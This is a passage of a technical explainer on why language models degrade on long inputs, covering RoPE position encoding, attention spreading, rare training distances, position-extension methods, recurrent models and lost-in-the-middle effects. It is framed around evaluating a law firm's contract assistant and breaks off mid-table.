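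Veličković and colleagues also trained a network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. A set has no order, so position can't explain a failure. The network's attention was sharp on sets of the size used in training but spread out as the sets repeatedly doubled in size. For the same task, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 99.2% to 24.1% as the sets grew, though each answer depended on only one item.

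Making the attention much sharper raised the lowest score only to 43.4%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) offers an explanation. Networks trained on 16 items keep small errors in their scores, because training rarely presents two items close enough in value for the errors to matter. Among thousands of items, the largest are so close together that the errors change their order. So a task that needs only one item at every size can still get harder as the number of items grows. PosGen's recursive pattern mostly avoids this, because the needed numbers always have the same neighbours. The semi-recursive pattern may not, since telling 130 places back from 131 could be harder than telling four from five.

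The number of tokens affects full language models too. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no position encoding, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. It still broke down from about 2,400 tokens. On a collection of books, its perplexity rose from 14.6 at 2,000 tokens to 326.9 at 4,000. Multiplying all its attention scores by 1.2, which concentrates the attention weights, lowered the perplexity at 4,000 tokens to 16.0 without retraining. The team also tried a range of multipliers on a matching model with RoPE, but none changed the length at which it broke down.

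This is fairly good evidence that crowding made the first model fail and that the RoPE model had some other problem as well. The evidence isn't perfect, because a model without a position encoding can still get some information about position from the restriction that each token can draw only on earlier ones.

In *LM-Infinite*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the two factors separately in LLaMA, a Meta model trained on 2,000-token sequences, and found that unseen distances and the number of tokens both raised its loss. When they capped all distances at the largest value from training, the model's loss on scientific papers still rose steadily with length. When they limited how many tokens the model could attend to but left the distances uncapped, the loss rose sharply just past the trained length. It stayed fairly stable only when they did both.

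PosGen's results partly separate the effect of position encoding from the effect of attention weights spreading out. YaRN changes the position encoding and also adjusts the attention scores to keep the weights from spreading out. Wang and colleagues kept that adjustment in their experiments, so either change could explain the rise from 65.3% to 95.9% with YaRN on the recursive pattern. Resonance changes only the position encoding. On the semi-recursive pattern, it raised scores from 18.0% to 29.8% with RoPE and from 33.7% to 48.5% with YaRN. These gains are better evidence that positions were part of the problem, though they don't show that positions were the whole problem.

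PosGen doesn't seem to be widely used under its own name, but later researchers have used similar tests. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* trains a model on 64-token sequences of a task called 2Back, in which attention stays fixed on a constant distance. At 512 tokens, that attention pattern blurs. Replacing softmax with a function that concentrates the attention weights kept the pattern clearer up to three times the trained length, which suggests that search load contributed to the blurring.

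*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested a similar remedy on a task in which the model compares the current letter with the one *N* places back. The task takes one comparison whatever *N* is, but performance fell as *N* grew, and a version of softmax designed to counter spreading did not prevent the decline. According to the paper, the cause is the way attention responds to the letters themselves, not imprecise positions. So a tester who has ruled out search load still can't assume that position is the only other explanation.

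### What a failure would support

A tester with full access to a model could do much better than compare scores at two lengths. The tester would first confirm that the model knows the rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that if an answer depends only on the description of a subproblem, changing the surrounding text shouldn't change the prediction. In the recursive pattern, the tester can present only the last four numbers before place 250. If the model predicts the next number correctly from those four but incorrectly from the full sequence, the surrounding tokens caused the error.

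The next step is to find out whether the problem was the number of tokens or their distance. RoPE works from position numbers, which the tester can assign freely. One run could use only 64 tokens but leave a gap of 192 in the numbering before the last four. The first 60 tokens would then appear between 196 and 255 places away from the last one, but the model would have no more tokens to search. Another run could use all 256 tokens but cap the distances at 63, as Han and colleagues capped them in LLaMA.

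If the model fails only in the run with the gap, unseen distances are the more likely cause. If it fails only in the run with the cap, the more likely cause is the number of tokens. It might also fail in both, or fail only when the two changes are combined. PosGen has no such controls, so a low score on it is a good reason to suspect the position encoding but does little to rule out other causes.

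### What a pass would support

A pass is easier to interpret in one way. If a model keeps its accuracy as both the positions and the search load grow, it has handled both, for that pattern and range of lengths. But this conclusion holds only if the pattern forces the model to use distant tokens, and two of PosGen's three patterns don't.

On the recursive pattern, a model that ignored everything except the last four tokens would score 100% at any length. Han and colleagues showed something similar on ordinary text when they kept a Llama 2 model's loss low across 200 million tokens by letting it attend only to the opening tokens and the most recent few thousand. A contract assistant that worked like this could write fluently about a bundle of documents while missing nearly everything in it.

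The chain-of-thought pattern looks more demanding, because every answer depends on the first number. With this choice of *h*, though, there is a shortcut. Each new number is the first number plus the latest three. If we subtract the equation for one number from the equation for the next, the first number cancels out:

> next number = 2 × latest number − the number four places back (modulo 17)

In the example, after 3, 5, 2, 11, 4, the shortcut gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, then 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, then 2 × 4 − 11 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17. These match the original rule, and the shortcut works for every new number except the first. A model can therefore do almost perfectly without using the start of the sequence.

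It is not known whether the trained models found the shortcut. They could have scored 98.7% and 99.6% with or without it, so those scores don't show that a model could retrieve a token from 250 places back. Only the semi-recursive pattern, as Wang and colleagues describe it, seems to require such retrieval, and the best score on it was 48.5%. That pattern is also the closest of the three to what the law firm needs, since the assistant has to return to different definitions and schedules as it works through a bundle. A better version of the chain-of-thought pattern would require a different distant token at each step, so that the model couldn't work it out from recent answers.

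Passing an easy test also doesn't show that position has little effect on harder tasks. Suppose that moving from 128,000 to 400,000 tokens lowers the success rate of a single lookup from 99.9% to 99.5%. A test of single lookups would barely show the difference. But if errors are independent, the failure rate on a question that needs twelve correct lookups would rise from 1.2% to 5.8%, well past the firm's 2% limit. Synthetic tests are easy to generate, so a tester can run the thousands of items needed to detect such a small drop, but has to plan for it.

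PosGen's accuracy is also an average over the 192 positions from the 65th to the 256th, so it doesn't show where the errors occur. A score of 65.3% could mean that the model was right about 65% of the time at every position, or that it was perfect up to about the 185th token and guessed from there on. The first model would be unreliable as soon as it left the trained range, while the second would be reliable up to nearly three times the trained length. Even a score of 95.9% could come from a model that was perfect until the last eight positions and guessed at those. Accuracy at each position would distinguish these cases, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

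The firm would also want to know how many whole sequences were free of errors. The best score in the table is 99.58% before rounding. If errors are independent, a model with that score gets all 192 numbers right in only about 45% of sequences.

### From small models to a contract assistant

The models in the PosGen experiments had two layers and learned one rule from thousands of examples. An assistant has learned from a huge variety of text, and its customers can't train it on PosGen sequences, renumber its tokens or inspect its attention. The firm could explain the rule in a prompt and ask for the next number after sequences of different lengths. The result would then also depend on how well the assistant follows instructions and does addition, and on whether it writes out intermediate steps. The firm would first have to check that the assistant makes almost no mistakes on short sequences.

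Wang and colleagues' work on larger models suggests that a PosGen score may predict little about performance on other tasks. They applied YaRN, with and without Resonance, to Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, extending their range from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger. Resonance had added nearly 15 points to YaRN's score on PosGen's semi-recursive pattern, but it raised the average score by only 0.2 to 1.0 points on six tasks from L-Eval, a benchmark that includes questions about lectures and novels. Better handling of positions evidently did little to overcome whatever else made the L-Eval tasks hard. On one of them, which tests understanding of code, no version scored above 6%.

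Wang and colleagues also knew where the unseen positions began, because they had chosen the trained length. The firm probably doesn't know its assistant's trained length. If the assistant passes a constant-difficulty test at 400,000 tokens, it may be handling unseen positions, or the provider may have trained it on sequences that long. The firm may not care which is true for bundles of 400,000 tokens, but the difference matters when a client sends one of 600,000, because a pass inside the trained range is no evidence of how the assistant will perform beyond it.

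## Why do models fail at positions they did not see in training?

A model can go from working normally to producing useless output within a few thousand tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens. When Han and colleagues ran it on scientific papers, its perplexity rose from 3.8 at about 4,000 tokens to roughly 8,500 at 8,000. At the longer length, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in 8,500. Scientific papers don't become that much harder to predict halfway through, so the cause must be how the model handles length. RoPE, the method Llama 2 uses to represent position, explains much of the failure.

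### How RoPE represents distance

To calculate an attention score, a model produces two lists of numbers, a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. It multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. In Llama 2, each attention head uses lists of 128 numbers.

RoPE groups the 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before the model calculates the score, it rotates each arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair's arrow turns 10 degrees per token. It turns 200 degrees for a token at position 20 and 170 degrees for a token at position 17. If the two arrows started out pointing the same way, they end up 30 degrees apart. They would also end up 30 degrees apart at positions 1,020 and 1,017, because the rotation between them depends only on the distance between the tokens.

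Each pair adds to the score in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its two arrows. For two tokens at distance *m*, the total is:

> score = sum over all pairs *j* of *a*<sub>j</sub> cos(*m*θ<sub>j</sub> + φ<sub>j</sub>)

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the speed of pair *j*, and *a*<sub>j</sub> and φ<sub>j</sub> depend on what the two tokens are. The speeds differ greatly. Wang and colleagues describe each pair by its wavelength, the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn:

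> λ<sub>j</sub> = 2π × *b*<sup>2*j*/*d*</sup>

In this formula, *d* is the length of the list and *b* is a constant called the base. Llama 2 has *d* = 128 and *b* = 10,000, and its pairs run from *j* = 0 to *j* = 63:

| Pair *j* | Wavelength in tokens | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Turns within 32,768 tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.28 | 652 | 5,215 |
| 16 | 62.8 | 65 | 522 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 52 |
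| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 8.0 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

The fast pairs show small differences in distance, but they repeat so often that they can't be used to tell a distance of 10 tokens from one of several thousand. The slow pairs can, much as the hour hand of a clock shows the difference between times when the minute hand is in the same position.

Pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one turn within the trained length, so training covers the whole circle for each of them. The other 18 never complete a turn, and the slowest rotates only 27 degrees in 4,096 tokens. On a longer input, all 18 produce angles that never occurred in training. Han and colleagues found that Llama 2's attention scores rose far above their usual values once inputs passed 4,000 tokens.

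A larger base and a longer trained length don't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose the law firm's assistant had lists of the same size, a base of 500,000 (the value in Meta's Llama 3) and a trained length of 128,000 tokens. Its slowest pair would need about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. In total, 15 pairs would not complete a turn in training, and all of them would reach new angles in a 400,000-token bundle.

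### Rescaling the angles

The simplest remedy is position interpolation, which squeezes the positions of a long input into the trained range. *YaRN* (2023) describes it as multiplying every position by *L*/*L*′ to extend a model from length *L* to length *L*′. Extending Llama 2 from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens means dividing every position by eight, so position 32,000 becomes position 4,000. No pair then goes beyond the angles it reached in training.

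Positional interpolation makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest pair now turns 7 degrees from one token to the next, down from 57. The model also has to handle fractional positions, which never occurred in training, so developers usually train it a little more. According to Wang and colleagues, the original LLaMA needed 1,000 further training steps to reach 16,000 tokens. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), which introduced the method for LLaMA, concludes that the extended models kept their ability on shorter inputs "relatively well". A firm that reviews mostly short contracts should therefore check that an extended model still does well on those.

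Developers can also raise the base. This leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the others by increasing amounts, so it preserves more of the detail about nearby tokens. But the base can't be raised indefinitely. Liu (2026) calculates in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* that with a very large base, the slow pairs turn so little per token that the computer's rounding erases the difference between one token and the next.

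YaRN treats the pairs differently according to their wavelength. With the settings its developers recommend for LLaMA models, it leaves pairs with wavelengths shorter than 1/32 of the trained length unchanged and stretches those with wavelengths longer than the trained length by the full extension factor. It blends the two treatments for pairs in between. In Llama 2, this leaves 21 pairs unchanged, blends 25 and fully stretches the 18 that never completed a turn.

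For an eightfold extension, a blended pair with a wavelength of 512 tokens is stretched to a wavelength of about 3,290. Wang and colleagues report that YaRN extended Llama 2's context window to 64,000 tokens with 400 further training steps.

YaRN still loses some precision over long distances. After an eightfold stretch, the slowest pairs rotate as far over a gap of 8,000 tokens as they used to over 1,000. The developer also has to choose the extension factor for some target length, and inputs beyond that length again produce angles the model did not see in training.

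Resonance RoPE, which Wang and colleagues tested on PosGen, adjusts the faster pairs. Their wavelengths are not whole numbers of tokens, so they never return to exactly the same angle. With a wavelength of 6.28 tokens, the fastest pair is 16 degrees short of a full turn after six tokens and 41 degrees past it after seven. Resonance RoPE rounds the wavelength to 6, which makes the angles repeat exactly every six tokens. Developers can calculate the rounded values in advance, so the change adds no work when the model runs.

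Wang and colleagues' theorem about new positions relies on this repetition. It covers only pairs whose wavelength is shorter than the trained length, so the 18 slow pairs still need YaRN or a similar method. It also treats each pair separately, whereas attention combines them. Wang and colleagues note that the fast pairs in Llama 2 would take more than 7 × 10<sup>51</sup> tokens to all return to their starting angles at the same time.

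Rounding probably matters less in a large model than in the small ones trained on PosGen. In Llama 2, the fastest pair makes almost exactly 113 turns in 710 tokens, so even without rounding, its angle at any position up to 8,192 is within about 0.02 degrees of one that occurred in training. In a model trained on 64-token sequences and tested on 256-token ones, the difference can reach about four degrees. This may partly explain why Resonance RoPE helped much more on PosGen than on questions about lectures and novels.

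### Other causes of failure

New angles are only part of the problem. A small base would avoid them, since with a base of 500, Llama 2's longest wavelength would be about 2,850 tokens and every pair would complete a turn in training. But *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) reports that a model with an unsuitable base can keep a low perplexity on long inputs while losing the ability to retrieve information from them. The paper attributes this to another property of RoPE: a token normally gives more attention to similar tokens than to random ones, and this preference weakens with distance. For each length, the paper derives a minimum base below which the preference is lost.

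Besides unseen distances and the growing number of tokens competing for attention, Han and colleagues identify a third cause, which concerns the input's opening tokens. When they plotted Llama 2's internal vectors, those for roughly the first 25 tokens lay far from the rest. The model relies on these vectors throughout a text, so a system that attends only to recent tokens to save computation performs badly once it drops the opening ones.

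*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* offers a reason why some tokens have such a role. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to collect puts the weight on "sink" tokens, which serve as placeholders. This works because queries and keys form two tight, separate clusters. On long inputs, the extra rotation damages the separation, and heads mix in information they would normally leave out.

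Han and colleagues' remedy attends only to the opening tokens and the most recent few thousand, so it leaves out the middle of a long text. They also tried a version in which each head in the higher layers can attend to its own selection of five extra tokens from the middle. This improved the retrieval of a hidden passkey by 37.2 percentage points, but raised the score on questions about research papers by only 1.2 points. Finding a passkey requires only a few tokens, but a termination clause may run to several hundred.

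### Long distances are rare in training

Models can also have trouble with positions within the trained length, where long distances between tokens are rare. In a sequence of *L* tokens, *L* − *i* pairs of tokens are *i* tokens apart. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the maximum distance. About 6% of all pairs are at least three-quarters of the sequence apart.

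Distances between tokens are even more unevenly represented in real training text, because many documents are short. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a public training corpus cut into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 tokens or more made up less than 5% of the total. The share can be much lower for a model that trains on long sequences only briefly. For Turing-20B-A2B, whose trained length is 128,000 tokens, distances above 96,000 would make up about 0.75% of the total even if every training sequence were one continuous document.

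An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,096. During training, they measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training text, while the other needed about a trillion. But both could handle 1,280 tokens once pairs of tokens that far apart had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. How often a model had trained on a given distance seemed to matter more than the maximum length of its training sequences.

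An and colleagues couldn't vary how often a distance appeared in training without also changing the total amount of training, so their experiments on already trained models give stronger evidence. Their method, STRING, replaces the largest distances with smaller ones that were common in training. In a nine-token input, the last token's distances from all nine tokens, including itself, are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING changes these to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small constant to the first six so that the nearest tokens still have the smallest distances.

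STRING requires no further training and leaves the text unchanged, but it raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on RULER from 66.6 to 81.7 at 128,000 tokens, the model's trained length. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B went from 53.7 to 84.6. Search load and question difficulty can't explain these gains, because only the distances changed. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can handle positions badly even when they occurred in its training.

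The gains depended heavily on the task. On InfiniteBench, Llama 3.1 70B's score for looking up a value by its key rose from 2.2 to 76.1, while its score for answering English questions about long texts rose only from 13.7 to 16.7. Poorly trained distances were evidently the main obstacle in the lookup task but not in question answering.

Even when training sequences are long, a model may get little practice using distant text, because developers often pack several documents into one sequence and prevent the model from using one document to predict another.

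Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, found that in training sequences of 16,000 tokens, 72.6% of the total training weight fell on predictions with fewer than 4,000 tokens of usable text before them. They then gave more weight to predictions with a lot of text before them, which raised the share of weight on those with at least 4,000 tokens from 27.4% to 30.3%.

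Even this small change raised Llama 3.1 8B's average RULER score from 87.1 to 89.3 within the trained length, and from 78.3 to 80.3 at lengths of 24,000 to 64,000 tokens. All seven models in the study improved, though none had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Training with shifted positions

Developers can also train a model on long distances without using longer texts. *PoSE* (2023) does this by skipping position numbers. If the numbering of a 64,000-token text skips 50,000 positions in the middle, the model processes the two halves as if they were 50,000 tokens further apart. The skips vary, so training covers many different distances.

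*Shuffle the Context* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a further step in which the model processes each training text twice, once with normal positions and once with a random skip. Training penalises the model for making different predictions in the two cases. The aim is to make its answers depend less on where the evidence is.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, which normally accepts 8,000 tokens, by training versions of it on 64,000-token sequences from books. For inputs beyond that length, they used YaRN. These are the average scores, on RULER up to 64,000 tokens and presumably also beyond it:

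| Training method | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 85.23 | 57.25 | 42.03 | 23.90 |
| PoSE | 87.20 | 67.47 | 58.21 | 43.18 |
| Li and colleagues, with skips | 87.87 | 69.29 | 59.43 | 44.74 |

The standard model's scores of 42 and 24 show that a YaRN extension can guarantee little. The model accepts 256,000 tokens but fails most of the test at that length. Its score also fell 28 points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, within its trained length, which is more than it fell in either of the next two doublings of length.

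Most of the improvement over standard training came from skipping positions, since PoSE alone scored nearly as well as the full method. The skips were as long as 64,000 tokens, so the model was trained on distances of up to nearly 128,000 tokens. An input of 128,000 tokens is therefore longer than any training text but contains few unseen distances. A developer could truthfully give either the length of the longest training text or the longest distance as the limit of the model's training.

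The same method helped Qwen3 4B less, which Li and colleagues trained on sequences of 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the model scored 45.3 with standard training, 44.6 with PoSE and 50.4 with their method, so in this case training with skipped positions did not help on its own.

The method increases the training time per step by about 60%. Training the standard models for longer helped little, so Li and colleagues ruled out the extra computing time as the reason for the gains. More worryingly, training with skips did worse on RULER's task of following a value from variable to variable. It scored 43.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.4 for standard training, even though its overall average was 12 points higher. A lawyer who needs to trace a liability cap through a series of amendments might be worse off with a model trained with skips.

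### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Models might still fail even if every distance were familiar, because RoPE uses the same rotations for two purposes. The rotations should let an attention head prefer relevant tokens to irrelevant ones at any distance, and also let it tell positions apart. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) studies how these aims conflict.

Suppose a head scores a termination clause and a price schedule at the same distance. The slow pairs give the clause a steady lead of 1, and a fast pair adds an amount that swings between 2 and −2 as the distance changes. The clause leads by 3 at distance zero but trails by 1 once the fast pair has made half a turn, although the wording of neither passage has changed. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal.

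If the fast pair's contribution ranged only between −0.5 and 0.5, the clause would score highest at every distance. But moving the clause by one token would barely change its score, and the head would have difficulty distinguishing the order of two adjacent words, a problem called positional insensitivity.

Longer inputs worsen the conflict between telling tokens apart and telling positions apart, because pairs of dimensions that barely rotate over short distances rotate noticeably over long ones. The part of a key's score advantage that stays constant across positions therefore shrinks. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as length increases, the chance that a key with the higher score at one position has the lower score at another approaches one half. RoPE's tendency to favour nearer tokens over much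 more distant ones disappears in the same way. Raising RoPE's base makes more pairs rotate slowly, which helps the attention head tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart.

Wu and colleagues also derive a maximum length for a given comparison between two keys. Beyond that length, the comparison must either reverse at more than a chosen share of distances or respond too weakly to a shift of one token. Their result doesn't depend on as many assumptions about the query and key vectors as earlier theory did, but it has several conditions:

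- It concerns one comparison in one head of one layer, and RoPE must rotate all the numbers in that head.
- The query and key vectors must stay the same at every length.
- It covers only a specified set of lengths, at each of which a bell-curve approximation must be accurate enough.
- The permitted share of reversals must fall within a certain range, or the formula gives no limit.

A length below the limit isn't necessarily safe either. The theorem only rules lengths out.

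This theorem therefore doesn't imply a maximum document length for a contract assistant. A complete model has many heads, and some can specialise in meaning while others track position. Du and colleagues report experiments in which multiple heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limitations. However, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the GraphWalks parents task at a million tokens, so at least one complete model can perform well at lengths where theory might lead us to expect problems. Anthropic's system card doesn't settle how the model represents position.

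The theory has led to a practical tool, which Wu and colleagues used to measure both weaknesses in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B across 49 versions of long-context tasks. Semantic reversal was relatively more of a problem in reasoning tasks, and positional insensitivity in tasks with several similar needles. The task rankings for the two models were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.66, but differed sharply on three tasks that ask for the item next to a given one. A firm therefore can't assume that a diagnosis of one model applies to another.

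Wu and colleagues then adjusted selected heads without retraining. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation for tasks prone to reversal, and strengthened the fast pairs for the other tasks. Accuracy rose by as much as 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. Qwen improved on 31 of the 49 versions and Llama on 32.

For each version, Wu and colleagues tried several strengths of adjustment and reported the best, using the same questions to choose it and to compare it with the original model. This makes the results look better than they would on new questions. If four adjustments were each exactly as good as the original model, the best of the four would still beat it about 80% of the time by chance, ignoring ties. Some of the adjustments may have been harmful, so the 80% figure isn't a precise benchmark, but gains on 63% to 65% of the versions are weak evidence that the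 method helps in general. The largest gains are harder to attribute to chance, and a test on new questions would show how much of them remained.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, called its state. It updates the state after each token and bases its predictions on the state alone, without looking back at individual tokens. It has no attention distances that could exceed those in training, but it can still fail on long inputs.

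Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) argue in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that a long text can push a recurrent model's state into a range of values that never occurred in training. They measured this in a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. By 8,192 tokens, the values in its state were spread almost twice as widely as at 2,048.

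Training normally starts each sequence with an empty state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead started some sequences with the state left over from a different text, to train the model on states typical of long inputs. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences kept their perplexity low up to 128,000 tokens. They also improved at finding a hidden passkey in inputs longer than those they were trained on. The official Mamba-2 models in these experiments had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

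A recurrent model's state can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long document, even if it resembles the states the model saw in training. *Every Token Counts* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a recurrent model compresses everything it has read into the same amount of space and can't go back to the original tokens. If the state doesn't retain a notice period from page 40, the model can't recover it on page 900.

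Hu and colleagues built a hybrid model with 8 billion parameters. It uses RoPE for the most recent 4,000 tokens. It divides older text into chunks of 64 tokens and attends to the ones that look most relevant, without any position encoding. They trained it on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and it found a single needle in inputs of 16 million tokens with almost perfect accuracy.

That is 500 times the trained length, but the training data included examples modelled on RULER's tasks. The model had therefore been trained on finding needles, so the result is a poor guide to its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on, such as finding every termination right in a contract.

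The hybrid design can also fail at positions the model can handle, if it selects the wrong older chunks. When Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch with a 4,000-token window for recent text, the models couldn't handle anything longer. They suspect that the window already supplied nearly everything the models needed in training, so the models never learned which older chunks to select. They solved this by starting with a 512-token window and enlarging it later. If a contract assistant fails to select the chunk containing a clause, it will answer as though the clause were not in the bundle.

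## Do full-size assistants fail when only length or position changes?

A researcher who trains a small model can renumber its tokens or inspect its attention, but someone testing a commercial assistant can usually change only the prompt. The tester can still test the effect of length or position by asking a question in a short prompt, then asking it again with unrelated text around it, or by moving the question from the end of the prompt to the middle. Suppose the law firm's assistant names the governing law correctly when given only the master agreement, but incorrectly when given the whole bundle. The answer depends on the same clause in both cases, so the extra text must have caused the error.

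### Models that can recite the evidence but not use it

A model may fail on a long input only because it never finds the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence, which contained the information needed for the answer, and a question, then put filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the prompt, where models tend to find it most easily. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks were school arithmetic, programming and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

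In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as successes. With essays as filler and inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, about as many as it did without filler, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On the sums, at only about 7,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 59 points from 96%, while the recitation score fell by 8 points.

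In one of their examples, the problem stated that x1 was 100, x2 equalled x1 and x3 was x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 was 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not work out x3. A contract assistant that failed like this could quote a liability cap accurately and then misapply it, so a lawyer who checked only the quotations would miss the error.

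The recitation check shows that the model could access the evidence, but a model that can copy a passage on request may still overlook it when asked to solve a problem.

### Blank and hidden filler

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and a second open model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 points of accuracy on every task, and Llama lost 48 on the sums. The team then moved the evidence next to the question and put all the whitespace before both. This kept the distance between evidence and question the same as in the short prompt, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

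Finally, they hid the filler from the models' attention while still counting its positions. The models attended to the same tokens as in the short problem, but with a gap in position numbers between the evidence and the question. This experiment applies the control that PosGen lacks to full language models. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama lost 50 points on the sums and 21.1 on MMLU. The smallest loss for either model on any task was 7.9 points.

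*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that distance alone harms a model, using a comparison that the earlier study lacked. The model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in neutral filler, which Liu either hid or left visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score barely dropped when the filler was visible but fell 46 points when it was hidden. Ordinary text always has something to attend to between two distant passages, so a gap of thousands of empty positions is probably unlike anything the model saw in training. The hidden-filler test may therefore measure how a model reacts to an unfamiliar gap more than how it handles a long document.

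Whitespace is a poor substitute for ordinary text too. Liu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% in a 4,096-token prompt with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. But Liu's retrieval tests used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the MMLU comparison with neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens. These results don't explain why Llama did much worse with 30,000 tokens of ordinary essays, which is still Du and colleagues' most relevant result for the firm.

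Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using only whitespace as filler. They didn't check recitation, because these models sometimes refused to recite. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on school arithmetic, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on the arithmetic. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its responses probably weren't answers. Claude's figures in the results table are also identical for two different tasks, which looks like a copying error. All three models are now old, and these results are weak evidence about any assistant the firm might use today.

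### Reciting the evidence first

A model that can copy distant evidence but can't use it may do better when that evidence is moved to a new, shorter prompt. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On school arithmetic problems padded with essays to about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding, so shortening the prompt doesn't explain the whole gain.

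GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER. At 128,000 tokens, its score rose from 63.2 to 65.4 on one and stayed at 88.2 on the other.

The firm could ask its assistant to copy out every termination clause with the definitions it relies on, and then ask the question again with only those passages. A lawyer can also read a few pages of copied clauses much faster than a whole bundle. But the second step can't recover anything the first one missed. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER comparison because failures in the first step made the two-step method's results worse than answering directly. The method helps a model use what it has found, but a request for every change-of-control clause depends mostly on finding them.

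### Lost in the middle

The position of the evidence in the prompt can matter as much as the prompt's length. When models answer questions about a collection of documents, they tend to do best if the relevant document comes first or last and worst if it comes in the middle. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle". *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that, when large models process natural text, the end of the prompt usually influences the output more than the beginning does.

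*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues that users can rely only on a model's accuracy at its worst position, because nobody can guarantee that the answer will be near the beginning or end of the input. The same applies to contracts, where the relevant amendment may be anywhere in the bundle.

Position can matter even when the input isn't especially long. *General Decision Models* (2026) combined results at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and found that all three models in one comparison made least use of a supporting sentence when it was near the middle. However, *Context Rot* (July 2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, placed a needle (the fact to be retrieved) at 11 depths and found no notable difference in performance.

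Alongside their benchmark audit, Zhang, Huang and colleagues put a school arithmetic problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated encyclopedia and news text. They tested nine models with 50 problems for each combination, so small differences could be due to chance.

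The largest differences are far too big for that. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. With unrelated prose of the same length, it solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle. So it could handle the middle of a 64,000-token prompt when the surrounding text didn't contain other arithmetic problems. Across the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end.

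Qwen 2.5 7B was the clearest exception. Even with unrelated prose, its score fell 29 points at 32,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000 when the problem was moved to the middle.

Four newer models did much better with worked solutions but not with unanswered problems. These are their accuracies at 64,000 tokens, in percent:

| Model | Worked solutions, end | Worked solutions, middle | Unanswered problems, end | Unanswered problems, middle |
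|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
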